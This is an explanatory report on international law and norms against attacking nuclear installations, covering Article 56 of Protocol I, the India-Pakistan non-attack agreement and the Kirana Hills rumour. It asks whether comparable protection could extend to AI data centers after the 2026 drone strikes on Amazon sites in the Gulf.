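# Norms and agreements against attacking nuclear installations, and whether they could protect AI data centers

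## What is the norm against attacking nuclear installations, and why is it compared with protection for AI facilities?

The norm against attacking nuclear installations is the expectation that states will not use armed force against nuclear power plants or other sites that make, use or store nuclear material. Some of it is treaty law, including two 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions that restrict attacks on nuclear power stations. Much of the rest is softer, made up of resolutions, a few regional and bilateral agreements, public statements and habit. *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (Mayhew, 2025), an overview from a research centre in Vienna, describes the whole as a patchwork.

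States have bombed nuclear sites despite the norm, in Iraq, Syria and most recently Iran, and Russian forces have held a Ukrainian nuclear power plant since 2022. Steven Hendrix, a lawyer and former US diplomat, wrote in Diplomatic Courier in July 2026 that the norm may be weakening, but that it is one of the few that nearly every major power still claims to support.

The comparison with AI became urgent on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of deliberately targeting commercial data centers like these in a military operation. Lawfare reported later in 2026 that several proposals for protecting civilian digital infrastructure had surfaced since the strikes. The nuclear rules are a natural place to look for a model.

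### Norm, stigma and taboo

A non-attack norm is a shared expectation that states will not attack a certain type of facility, whether or not a treaty forbids it. Stigma is condemnation of an act itself, so that whoever commits it must justify it and faces political consequences. For example, bombing a hospital carries a stigma that bombing a barracks in wartime does not, even though bombing the barracks may kill more people.

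*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005), a history of how nuclear weapons came to seem abhorrent, describes part of the mechanism as a burden of proof. Each additional treaty or forum in which a government would have to defend using the bomb makes that decision harder to defend. Tannenwald also defines a norm by what people believe about an act rather than by the fact that nobody does it, so counting attacks is a poor way to test a norm. A norm can survive an attack if other governments protest and the attacker feels obliged to give reasons, but it is at more risk if nobody asks for them.

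Tannenwald writes about the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, which is separate from the norm against attacking nuclear installations. A state that destroys a reactor with conventional bombs does not break the taboo. The taboo is also much stronger, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Tannenwald attributes some of that strength to a "bright line" between nuclear and other weapons, which means everyone would know at once if a government had crossed it. The norm against attacking nuclear installations has no such line, because governments can disagree about whether it covers an unfinished reactor or is broken by a missile that lands just outside a site's fence.

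A separate norm, nonproliferation, holds that states should not acquire nuclear weapons. Its main legal basis is the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows five declared nuclear powers to keep their weapons for the time being and bars the other members from getting any. This norm can conflict with the non-attack norm, because a government that suspects its neighbour of building a bomb may present an air strike as enforcement. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, as Geo News reported in *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in* (2026).

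Analysts disagree about how the norm against attacking nuclear installations fits with the norm of nonproliferation. Castelli, in *How can we protect nuclear facilities?*, argues that governments have gradually come to treat military force as a tool for preserving the nonproliferation regime, and that the most influential states resist a blanket ban on attacks for this reason. Hendrix argues that the regime depends on restraint, because governments that expect to be bombed will hide their facilities and limit inspections. Both could be right, since powerful states may want to keep the option of attacking even though using it may weaken the regime.

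### What counts as a nuclear installation

Nuclear installations differ a great deal in what they do and in what would happen if a bomb hit them.

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which it turns into electricity. Its core holds a large amount of highly radioactive material that keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so pumps must keep cooling the fuel. The pumps need electricity, normally from the grid (off-site power). The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine currently generates no electricity, but Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) notes that it still needs electricity to keep its fuel cool. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel can overheat and may cause a radiological release, the escape of radioactive material into the surroundings.

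Spent fuel from a reactor is stored, at first usually in a deep pool of water. It remains dangerously radioactive, and the pool needs cooling too. When Zaporizhzhia lost its grid connection in November 2026 and the operators had to save diesel, they kept the spent-fuel pool pumps running at two of the six units, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

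Research reactors are much smaller than power reactors. Scientists use them for experiments and to make medical isotopes, though some designs can also produce plutonium, one of the two usual materials for a bomb. The other is highly enriched uranium, which is made in enrichment plants. These plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily, to a few percent for most power reactors or to around 90 percent for weapons, and the same machines can do both. No chain reaction takes place in an enrichment plant, so a strike would mostly threaten people nearby with toxic chemicals and would be unlikely to cause anything like a reactor accident.

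A worried rival most wants to destroy enrichment plants and reactors suited to making plutonium, but bombing working power reactors and stores of fresh spent fuel would do the most harm to civilians. Treaty law concentrates on the danger to civilians, so it gives weaker protection to the sites that rivals most want to attack. Castelli points out that the 1977 protocols mention only "nuclear electrical generating stations" and leave out research reactors.

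### Safeguards and resolutions

The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its safeguards system, states account for their nuclear material and declare it, and inspectors verify the declarations. Safeguards matter to the non-attack norm because a state whose facility is open to inspectors has a strong complaint if someone bombs it. However, neither safeguards nor inspectors can physically stop an attack.

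Two bodies direct the agency. The Board of Governors has 35 member states and handles disputes such as the one with Iran. The General Conference includes every member and has passed several resolutions on attacks since 1981. Mayhew stresses that these resolutions express political will and are not legally binding, although he thinks they add to the pressure on governments to respect the rules that are. UN General Assembly resolutions on attacks are also recommendations. The UN Security Council can impose binding obligations, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, including one about its own attack or an ally's. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has no vote in any of these bodies. He has influence mainly as a witness, and he has repeatedly called attacking a nuclear facility "an absolute no-go".

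### Two bodies of law

International lawyers judge an attack under two separate bodies of law, and arguments about nuclear sites often run them together.

The law on resorting to force, which comes from the UN Charter, determines whether a state may use force at all. Article 2(4) prohibits force against other states, and the main exceptions are self-defence under Article 51 and action that the Security Council has authorised.

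The law of war governs how armed forces fight once a conflict exists, and it binds both sides, whoever started the fighting. Attackers may aim only at military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. A few kinds of object also have special protection, which can apply even when they are military objectives. Article 56 of the first 1977 protocol gives this protection to nuclear power stations.

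The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates raise separate questions under the UN Charter and the law of war. The Charter question is whether Iran had any right to use force on Emirati territory, which would require a convincing claim of self-defence. The law-of-war question is what the buildings were being used for. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from the same month, sets the Charter question aside and concludes that the strikes were unlawful under the law of war unless armed forces were using the buildings or almost certainly would. A strike can violate one body of law without violating the other, as when a state acting in lawful self-defence illegally hits a civilian building, or an aggressor hits a lawful target.

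Diplomatic statements are often less precise. In 1985 the IAEA General Conference held that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear installation would violate the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's statute. This strongly condemns such attacks, but it gives officers choosing targets during a war little guidance on which buildings they may lawfully attack.

### Data centers, and why a state might strike one

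A data center is a building or campus of networked computers that store data and run software, usually for people elsewhere. According to *Data Center Warfare* (2026), an article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, more than ten thousand operate worldwide, and even a traditional one may draw twenty megawatts or more, about as much power as fifteen to twenty thousand American homes use. Most do everyday work such as keeping backups and hosting websites.

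A frontier training cluster is a rarer kind of facility, in which a developer links a very large number of AI chips to train its most capable models. Copies of a trained model can run in many other data centers, so destroying the cluster would delay the next model but leave the current one working. The attacks of March 2026 hit Amazon's commercial cloud facilities in the Gulf, so they provide little direct evidence of how states would treat a frontier cluster.

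A data center may be attacked because of the military work it may be doing. Armed forces increasingly depend on AI to sort intelligence and help choose targets, and UNIDIR considers commercial cloud companies the only organisations currently able to provide computing on that scale. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says public reporting indicated that US forces had used AI-enabled systems in the 24 hours before the Gulf strikes, but nobody has shown publicly that the Amazon sites supported them. Google says that even work with Top Secret military data can run in its own data centers, and The Intercept (2026) observes that secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a given server holds a student's homework or Air Force research.

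Data centers are also convenient targets. They are large, expensive and impossible to move, and they depend on local power and water. A single hit on one can disrupt every organisation that relies on it.

The other reason is fear of what a rival may build. Some strategists think the first state to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) could dominate the others, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines a similar arrangement, in which states could escalate from cyberattacks to destroying data centers or chip supply chains. Its precedents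 are attacks on nuclear programmes, including the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's and the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

The nuclear comparison is closest for a peacetime strike on a rival's training cluster. Such a strike would resemble one on an enrichment plant, because the attacker would be acting on a forecast about a technology with both civilian and military uses. The UN Charter already forbids such a strike unless a claim of self-defence succeeds, so a stigma against it could mainly add political damage to the attacker. A cloud data center in wartime is more like a power station that supplies both an army and a city.

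### Main dates

The dates up to 2023 mostly follow Mayhew.

- **June 1977:** States adopt two Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions.
- **June 1981:** Israel destroys Iraq's Osirak research reactor.
- **December 1988:** India and Pakistan sign an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations.
- **September 1990:** The IAEA General Conference passes a further resolution against armed attacks on peaceful installations.
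- **September 2007:** Israel destroys the al-Kibar reactor in Syria.
- **March 2022:** Russian forces seize the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.
- **May 2023:** Grossi presents five principles for protecting Zaporizhzhia to the UN Security Council.
- **June 2025:** Israel, and then the United States, bomb nuclear sites in Iran.
- **March 2026:** Iranian drones strike Amazon data centers in the Gulf.
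- **September 2026:** The IAEA Board refers Iran to the Security Council.
- **November 2026:** Zaporizhzhia loses off-site power for the 28th time in the war.

### Could attacks on AI data centers be stigmatized, and should they be?

Much of the opposition to attacks on nuclear plants comes from the danger of radiation, which crosses borders and may reach the attacker's own people. After the power failure of November 2026, Grossi reminded both sides that "no one benefits from a nuclear disaster." Destroying a data center hurts its owner and customers, but an enemy may well gain. Whether attacks on AI data centers could be stigmatized therefore depends on whether some other harm, perhaps the loss of banking or medical services, can provoke similar opposition. The absence of a stigma today is weak evidence that one won't develop. Tannenwald recounts that in 1956 the chairman of the US Joint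 Chiefs of Staff wrongly predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them.

Whether attacks on data centers *should* be stigmatized is a separate question. A rule against them could protect civilians who unknowingly depend on the cloud. It could also protect an army's computers, or a project that other states have good reason to fear. Under such a rule, anyone who relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain a race to superintelligence would lose part of that threat. Better defences could also protect the buildings; Euronews (2026) reported them as an option after the Gulf strikes, alongside agreements that would make attacks illegal in war. The case for stigmatizing attacks may well differ between a data center that keeps a hospital's records and a cluster that trains frontier models.

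## What does the law of war say about attacking a nuclear plant?

The first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions (Protocol I), which applies to wars between states, prohibits states that have joined it from attacking a working nuclear power plant in almost all circumstances. In 1956 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had proposed making dams, dykes and nuclear power stations immune from attack, according to IAI, an Italian research institute. Governments negotiating in the 1970s could not agree on complete immunity, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. They settled on strong protection with an exception, both set out in Article 56 of Protocol I.

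### What Article 56 forbids

Article 56 covers "works or installations containing dangerous forces, namely dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations". The dangerous forces are the water behind a dam or the radioactive material in a power plant. The word "namely" limits the list to these three types of installation. The ICRC recommends treating chemical plants and oil refineries the same way, but the treaty does not require it.

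The ICRC stresses that becoming a military objective does not by itself make a nuclear power plant lawful to attack. An attack is still unlawful if it may release dangerous forces and so cause severe losses among civilians. Article 56 applies only when both conditions are met, so it would not forbid an attack on an outlying warehouse if no radioactive material could escape, or an attack that would cause only a leak too small to harm many people, although other rules might.

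The word "may" sets a low threshold. *Dangerous forces* (Zeith and Giorgou, 2022), a legal analysis from the ICRC, argues that the attacker must show that no such disaster can follow. The evidence would include the weapons it plans to use, the condition of the plant's safety systems, whether the plant has secure off-site power, and how many people live nearby. Severe losses include deaths years later from radiation or contaminated food.

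Unlike the ordinary rule of proportionality, Article 56 does not weigh this harm against the military advantage. Völkerrechtsblog summarizes Article 56 as allowing an army to attack a plant when the advantage outweighs the danger, which makes the rule sound weaker than it is.

Lawyers also disagree about when to apply the test. In *Protecting Nuclear Facilities from Military Attack* (1992), the American lawyer Burrus Carnahan concluded that Article 56 would not have prohibited the US bombing of two small research reactors at Tuwaitha in Iraq in January 1991, even if the article had applied, because little or no radioactivity escaped. He judged the attack by its outcome, while Zeith and Giorgou ask what the attacker could have foreseen. Their approach fits the words "may cause" better, since a reckless attack is still unlawful if it happens to cause no harm.

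Article 56 extends the ban to other military objectives at or near a plant. An army may not shell a gun battery beside a reactor if the shelling may cause the same kind of disaster. To discourage anyone from using a plant as a shield, the article requires the side that controls it to try to keep military objectives away. It allows guards and weapons there only to defend the plant. But Zeith and Giorgou point out that an air-defence crew may struggle to tell an aircraft attacking the plant from one flying past, and may draw an attack onto the site by firing.

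The article also forbids attacking a plant in reprisal for the enemy's violations. States may mark their plants with three bright orange circles and send the enemy a list of locations, but an unmarked plant has the same protection.

### When a plant loses its special protection

A nuclear power plant loses special protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. Zeith and Giorgou explain the three adjectives:

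- **Regular:** the supply is continuous or nearly so, which excludes an occasional emergency delivery.
- **Significant:** it has a real and important effect on the military operation.
- **Direct:** it has a close and immediate link to the operation itself. Feeding a shared grid that the army also uses does not count, and neither does powering an arms factory.

They add that only the highest levels of command should decide that a plant has lost its protection.

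A parallel exception for military objectives near a plant is easier to satisfy, because a firing gun battery obviously supports military operations directly. The battery's protection therefore depends almost entirely on whether the enemy has a feasible way to stop it from firing other than attacking it.

### Example: a reactor that feeds a city and a radar base

Suppose a nuclear plant supplies a city of a million people and, through the same grid, an air-defence radar base fifty kilometres away. An enemy wants to shut down the radar before launching an air raid.

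The enemy could argue that the plant is a military objective because the radar runs on its electricity. Even if so, Article 56 forbids an attack that may release radiation and kill many civilians. The enemy could hardly rule that out when attacking an operating reactor near a large city, so it would have to rely on the exception.

The supply is regular, since the radar runs day and night. Whether it is significant depends on the base's backup power. If diesel generators can run the radar for weeks, losing the plant would make little difference. But the plant feeds a shared grid, so the supply is not direct and the attack would be unlawful.

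Suppose a dedicated cable runs from the plant to the base. The support could then be regular, significant and direct, and the attacker would have to show that it had no other feasible way to end that support. It almost certainly would have one, such as cutting the cable, destroying the transformer at the base or bombing the radar. According to Mayhew, the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Protocol I describes cutting power lines as a relatively simple way to stop the supply without risking a release. Zeith and Giorgou also suggest giving a warning with a deadline, and note that the general duty to take precautions may itself require the attacker to choose a target further down the power line.

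The attacker's best objection is probably that engineers can repair a cable in days, whereas a wrecked reactor would stay off for years. But the attacker could cut the cable again. It would have to do so close to the radar, because the plant needs its own connection to the grid to keep its fuel cool.

Even if the attacker met every condition, the rest of the law of war would still apply. Article 56 requires all practical precautions against a release. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive, and shutting down one radar would not justify fallout over a city. Mayhew notes that Protocol I also bans methods of warfare expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Zeith and Giorgou find it hard to imagine a lawful attack that spreads contamination wherever the wind takes it. These general rules also govern attacks on data centers, which have no equivalent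 of Article 56.

### Civil wars and customary law

The second 1977 protocol (Protocol II) applies to civil wars. Its Article 15 repeats the central ban of Article 56 without the exception for plants that supply military power. A government fighting rebels who hold a nuclear plant therefore may not attack it if doing so could cause a disastrous radioactive release, even if the plant powers the rebels' headquarters. But unlike Article 56, Article 15 does not mention military objectives near the plant.

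Customary law, which consists of practices that states accept as legally binding, applies even to states that have joined neither protocol. Rule 42 in the ICRC's list of customary rules requires both sides to take "particular care" if they attack a nuclear plant or a military objective near it, to avoid a radioactive release and severe civilian losses. This is much weaker than Article 56 because it regulates an attack without forbidding it. Rule 42 matters mainly once a plant has become a military objective, because customary law already prohibits attacks on civilian objects.

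### Which states have joined

Protocol I has 174 parties and Protocol II has 169, compared with 196 for the Geneva Conventions. But several of the states most involved in attacks on nuclear sites are not parties to the protocols.

| State | Protocol I | Protocol II |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
| Iraq | Party since 2010 | Not a party |
| Israel | Not a party | Not a party |
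| Russia | Party since 1989 | Party since 1989 |
| Syria | Party since 1983 | Not a party |
| Ukraine | Party since 1990 | Party since 1990 |
| United States | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |

Iraq joined Additional Protocol I more than two decades after its air strikes on Iran's Bushehr reactors. Of the conflicts between these states, only the war in Ukraine has involved attacks on nuclear sites while Article 56 bound both sides.

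Protocol I also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a normally civilian object is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, and *What Is America's Obligation to Avert Targeting Power Reactors*, a notice from the US nonproliferation group NPEC, quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual as denying that customary law contains such a presumption. The manual also states that electric power stations are generally important enough to qualify as military objectives. An American officer deciding whether to bomb a nuclear plant would therefore start with fewer legal obstacles than an officer from a state that has joined Protocol I.

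### Facilities and treaties that leave gaps

Article 56 leaves out research reactors, enrichment plants, separate fuel stores and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. In practice, the ban also doesn't cover an unfinished power reactor with no fuel inside, because it has no radioactive material to release.

*From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) emphasises that general rules still protect these places. However, an attacker that believes an enrichment plant is part of a weapons programme will probably call it a military objective. The remaining limits would then be proportionality and precautions, which both leave much to the attacker's judgement.

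Some of these omissions are more dangerous than others. *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* notes that an attack on a research reactor would often have only local effects, and that fuel in dry storage casks is unlikely to contaminate a wide area. A densely packed pool of hot spent fuel could be far worse if it lost its water. Zeith and Giorgou treat fuel storage at a power plant as part of the plant, so the most worrying omissions for civilians are probably separate storage sites and reprocessing plants with large amounts of radioactive material. Rodriguez and Sukin (2022) single out both in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

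Two other treaties cover damage to nuclear facilities, but both exclude the activities of armed forces during armed conflict. The 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism makes it a crime to damage a nuclear facility in a way that releases radioactive material or risks doing so, with intent to cause serious harm or coerce a government. A 2005 amendment to the convention on the physical protection of nuclear material requires states to guard their facilities and punish sabotage. The exclusion was the most divisive issue for the experts who drafted the amendment, and Iraq complained that the same exclusion in the terrorism convention would leave room for state terrorism.

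Regional agreements go further in a few places. VCDNP's *Attacks on nuclear facilities* (2022) cites the agreement between India and Pakistan and the 1996 African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, which it identifies as the only multilateral treaty on such attacks apart from the two protocols.

### Do these gaps call for new law?

Carnahan called the existing text "lengthy, complex, vague and incomplete" and argued that even a military planner who wanted to obey it would face formidable obstacles. He has a point about the exception, because Article 56 does not specify how much electricity is "significant". The explanation that a shared grid does not count as "direct" support comes from the ICRC's commentary, which is influential but not binding. Military planners often treat a national grid as a single system, and on that view every power station supports the war. The Energy Central commentary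 *When Nuclear Plants Become Military Targets* reports that Russia claims its strikes on Ukraine's electrical system and nuclear facilities comply with Protocol I.

George Aldrich, the chief US negotiator of Protocol I, disagreed with this sort of pessimism. In *Prospects for United States Ratification of Additional Protocol I* (1991), he judged the treaty as a whole practicable for armed forces. The radar example suggests that Article 56 can be workable too, since an officer need not decide what "significant" means if cutting a cable would achieve the same result as attacking the plant.

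*From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* warns that governments could stretch the exception, but proposes reading the present law more strictly instead of replacing it. A state that invoked the exception would need specific evidence about the plant and a written risk assessment completed before the strike. It would also have to choose temporary or reversible measures where they could achieve the same military aim. At the most dangerous sites, it would presume that cooling, containment and emergency power systems were off limits. Armed forces could adopt these rules without a new treaty, although those most inclined to attack have the least reason to adopt them.

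Rodriguez and Sukin propose amending the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty to prohibit military targeting of nuclear facilities, broadly defined and under any conditions. They argue that an unambiguous ban would at least deprive attackers of a legal excuse. However, they overstate one gap in current law when they write that an army could lawfully destroy a nuclear plant as collateral damage while attacking a legitimate target nearby. Protocol I generally forbids its parties from attacking military targets near a plant if a disastrous release may follow, so the warning applies better to states outside the protocol.

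Michal Onderco and Clara Egger reply in *Why a New Convention to Protect Nuclear Installations in War Is a Bad Idea* (2022) that the law does not necessarily have gaps, and that new rules could be counterproductive when existing ones have failed to deter attacks. Their argument is stronger for power plants, because Article 56 had bound Russia for more than three decades when its forces seized Zaporizhzhia, and campaigning for a new ban could imply that the old one permits such attacks. The argument is weaker for enrichment plants and research reactors, which no special rule protects.

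A new treaty would still need the consent of governments that want to keep the option of bombing those sites, and earlier talks on one ended without agreement. An amendment to the Nonproliferation Treaty would not bind Israel, which has never joined it. Agreement would also be hard to reach. In August 2022, Russia blocked the final document of the treaty's review conference over language about safety at the Zaporizhzhia plant.

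## What did India and Pakistan agree in 1988, and has the agreement worked?

In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have told each other where those installations are. Mayhew identifies this as the only bilateral treaty on the subject. It protects more than Article 56 does, since it covers enrichment plants and research reactors and makes no exception for a site that supports the military. Neither country had attacked the other's nuclear sites before 1988, and neither is known to have done so since, so it is hard to say how much difference the agreement has made.

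### Fear of a raid on Kahuta

In the early 1980s Pakistan was enriching uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and Indian leaders suspected that it wanted a bomb. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. A 1981 US intelligence estimate (National Security Archive) predicted that if Pakistan kept working towards nuclear weapons, India would have to either accept a probable arms race or destroy Pakistan's facilities. The Indian Air Force studied whether it could attack Kahuta that same year, according to the analyst W.P.S. Sidhu (Brookings, *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*).

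Pakistan answered with threats. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024), the fullest history of the agreement, recounts one made at an IAEA meeting in Vienna in 1983. Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that if India bombed the installations around Islamabad, Pakistan would bomb those in Mumbai. Dawn's *A leaf from history* describes a similar warning in 1984, after an alleged plan for Israeli aircraft to attack Kahuta from Indian bases. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) summarizes a CIA memorandum from August 1984 that called an Indian strike a "near-term possibility". The memorandum predicted that Pakistan would hit Indian nuclear facilities in return and that a full-scale war would follow.

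Such raids could have killed many civilians. A study by Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, found that blowing a hole in Pakistan's power reactor at Karachi could release enough radioactive iodine to cause "heavy casualties" from thyroid cancer (described in National Security Archive, 2025).

In December 1985 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and the Pakistani president, Zia-ul-Haq, promised at a joint press conference not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gandhi the troubleshooter* quoted an Indian political scientist who thought the promise had "blunted" the nuclear issue. Officials then needed three rounds of talks to turn it into a text. Brasstacks, a huge Indian military exercise in 1986 and 1987, alarmed Pakistan again and may have made the talks more urgent.

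Mehmood reports that the main dispute was over Pakistan's request for a clause on regular contacts. India feared that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce inspections, and Pakistan eventually dropped the request. The Reagan administration encouraged the talks because it hoped they would lead to limits on both weapons programmes. That hope ended in May 1998, when both countries tested nuclear weapons.

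The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement in Islamabad on 31 December 1988, while Gandhi was visiting Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto. According to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), it entered into force on 27 January 1991, and the two countries first exchanged lists on 1 January 1992.

### What the text says

The agreement has a preamble and three short articles, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces in full. Article I bars each country from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly," any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other. India therefore could not lend an airfield to Israeli bombers, as in the alleged plan of 1984. Neither state could send a militant group to attack a reactor, though Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South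 Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, notes that the ban does not cover militants who act on their own. Because the ban applies only to action "aimed" at nuclear installations, a missile that missed an airbase and hit a fuel store would not clearly break the agreement.

The agreement defines an installation broadly. The definition covers power and research reactors; plants for fuel fabrication, enrichment, isotope separation and reprocessing; any other installation with nuclear fuel or materials "in any form"; and any place that stores significant quantities of radioactive material. It is not limited to peaceful sites, so a plant that makes material for bombs has the same protection as a civilian power station.

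It is less clear whether the agreement covers warhead stores. They contain nuclear material, so a literal reading includes them, but Dalton points out that the text does not mention them and that few, if any, existed in 1988. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers plants under construction, though Dalton thinks a state need not list a plant until the plant holds nuclear material.

Article II requires each state to give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations on 1 January each year and whenever there is a change. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections, penalties or a forum for disputes. It doesn't mention cyberattack, although "any action" could include malicious software that wrecks a cooling system.

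### How the lists work when neither side believes them

Analysts in both countries widely assume the lists are incomplete. A week after the first exchange, a news agency quoted unnamed Pakistani sources as saying India had left out important sites. Dalton reports that some analysts think each side omits an enrichment plant, and he can't imagine either country declaring where it keeps its warheads. Both governments keep the lists secret, so outsiders can't check.

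Doubts like these do less harm to this agreement than to a treaty that limits weapons. They could wreck a weapons treaty, because every hidden missile would give the cheat an advantage. Under this agreement, a state that hides a site gains no extra power to attack and gives up some of the site's protection.

If a government lists an enrichment plant, the other side's air force can mark the area as off limits, and its leaders cannot later claim they didn't know about the plant. But listing also confirms what the plant is and roughly where it stands, which an enemy could exploit if the agreement collapsed. This adds almost no risk for a big power reactor, since anyone can find it on a satellite image. For a warhead store the risk may be too great, because the store's safety depends on the enemy not finding it. Both states therefore have reason to list what is already visible and leave out what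 they would most hate to lose. States listing AI sites would be tempted to do the same.

The lists are also imprecise. Only the 1999 lists are public, and Mehmood found that they give coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds, which introduces an error of up to about two kilometres. He adds a further margin because the point given need not be the exact site, and concludes that an installation could lie anywhere in a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres, an area of up to about 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the two governments gave only the coordinates of a nearby town. This imprecision makes the lists nearly useless for aiming a bomb, but also less useful for avoiding an accidental strike, unless pilots stay out of the whole circle.

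Article I forbids attacks on "any" nuclear installation, which suggests that a site is protected even if its owner leaves it off the list. But NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, an overview from a US nonproliferation group, describes the pledge as applying to listed facilities. Mehmood treats the status of unlisted sites as a question that the two governments still need to settle.

Mehmood also argues that omitting a site is not a violation, because Article II lets each state decide what to list. There is little support for this in the text, which requires each state to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" and doesn't mention choosing among them. A better explanation is that both governments tolerate omissions, because each probably has something to hide and neither could prove that the other had omitted a site without revealing what its own intelligence agencies know.

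### The crises it has outlasted

The exchanges continued through the Kargil war of 1999, a military standoff in 2002 and the air battles of 2019. The agreement has lasted even as the fighting has become more serious. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), India's responses to terrorism grew in intensity and scope over the three crises from 2016 to 2025, and Pakistan's responses to India grew stronger in 2019 and 2025.

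The agreement's most awkward moment came in May 1998. Early on the day of its first nuclear tests, Pakistan summoned the Indian high commissioner and warned of the consequences if India, perhaps with Israeli help, attacked Pakistani nuclear sites. India replied that it stood by its obligations and cited the 1988 agreement. Israel denied planning an attack, and the United States concluded that one was unlikely.

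In 1998, seven years after the agreement took effect, the Pakistani government still thought a strike possible enough to issue threats. The agreement had therefore not "laid to rest" fears of this kind, contrary to what Mehmood writes. But it did give India something specific to reaffirm, which was more useful than a general statement of peaceful intentions.

### The fighting of May 2025 and the Kirana Hills rumour

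In April 2025 a terrorist attack killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which governs how it shares river water with Pakistan. In May the two countries attacked each other with drones and aircraft until the United States brokered a ceasefire.

On the night of 9 May Indian aircraft hit several military targets in Pakistan. Speculation followed that one of them was Kirana Hills, which Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* describes as a suspected nuclear storage site. The official statements were as follows:

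- **India:** Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who directed air operations, denied it. The Express Tribune reports that he sarcastically thanked a questioner for telling him there was a nuclear facility there, and said India had not targeted the hills, whatever they contained.
- **The IAEA:** A spokesperson said that, on the information available to the agency, there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan", as Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) reported.
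- **Pakistan:** The government did not admit to a leak. A letter in which it appeared to do so was a forgery, according to the fact-checkers at Factly.

The IAEA's statement does not settle whether a bomb fell on Kirana Hills, because a strike that blocked a tunnel entrance, for example, might release no radiation. The main reasons to think India spared the site are that India denied hitting it and that the reports of a strike were rumours. Bharti's joke also touched on a real difficulty, since if Pakistan keeps warheads in the hills and has never listed the site, it could hardly complain that India had broken a promise to avoid it.

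The two governments exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026, simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts this as the 35th consecutive exchange. Pakistan's announcement contained no complaint about the events of May 2025.

### Was it the agreement or deterrence?

NTI's *Risky Business* (2025) credits the agreement with keeping nuclear sites out of the May 2025 fighting, and notes that the agreement held even as India suspended the much more elaborate water treaty. But it attributes this to each side's fear of catastrophic fallout, including on its own territory, and that fear would exist without any agreement.

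Dalton is more sceptical. He regards the agreement as merely symbolic and thinks any stabilizing influence it once had disappeared long ago. He expects each side to attack the other's nuclear weapons sites in an escalating war, whether or not the agreement covers them.

The history before 1988 suggests that deterrence explains the absence of attacks. India refrained from bombing Kahuta for years without a treaty, while Pakistan threatened to bomb Mumbai if India attacked. According to one account that Mehmood discusses, India, unlike Israel, was not confident that it could destroy its rival's nuclear programme without suffering a similar attack. An attack has been even more dangerous since 1998. Each country had roughly 170 warheads by 2024, and either might mistake a raid on its nuclear sites for the start of an attempt to disarm it.

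The agreement may still help prevent accidents, which deterrence does little to stop. Mehmood suggests that both armed forces load the listed coordinates into their planning systems as places to avoid, and that a commander would need permission from political leaders to attack one. He also believes that both countries have been able to relax the air defences around their nuclear sites. These would be real benefits, but he infers most of them and acknowledges that outsiders can't verify secret war plans.

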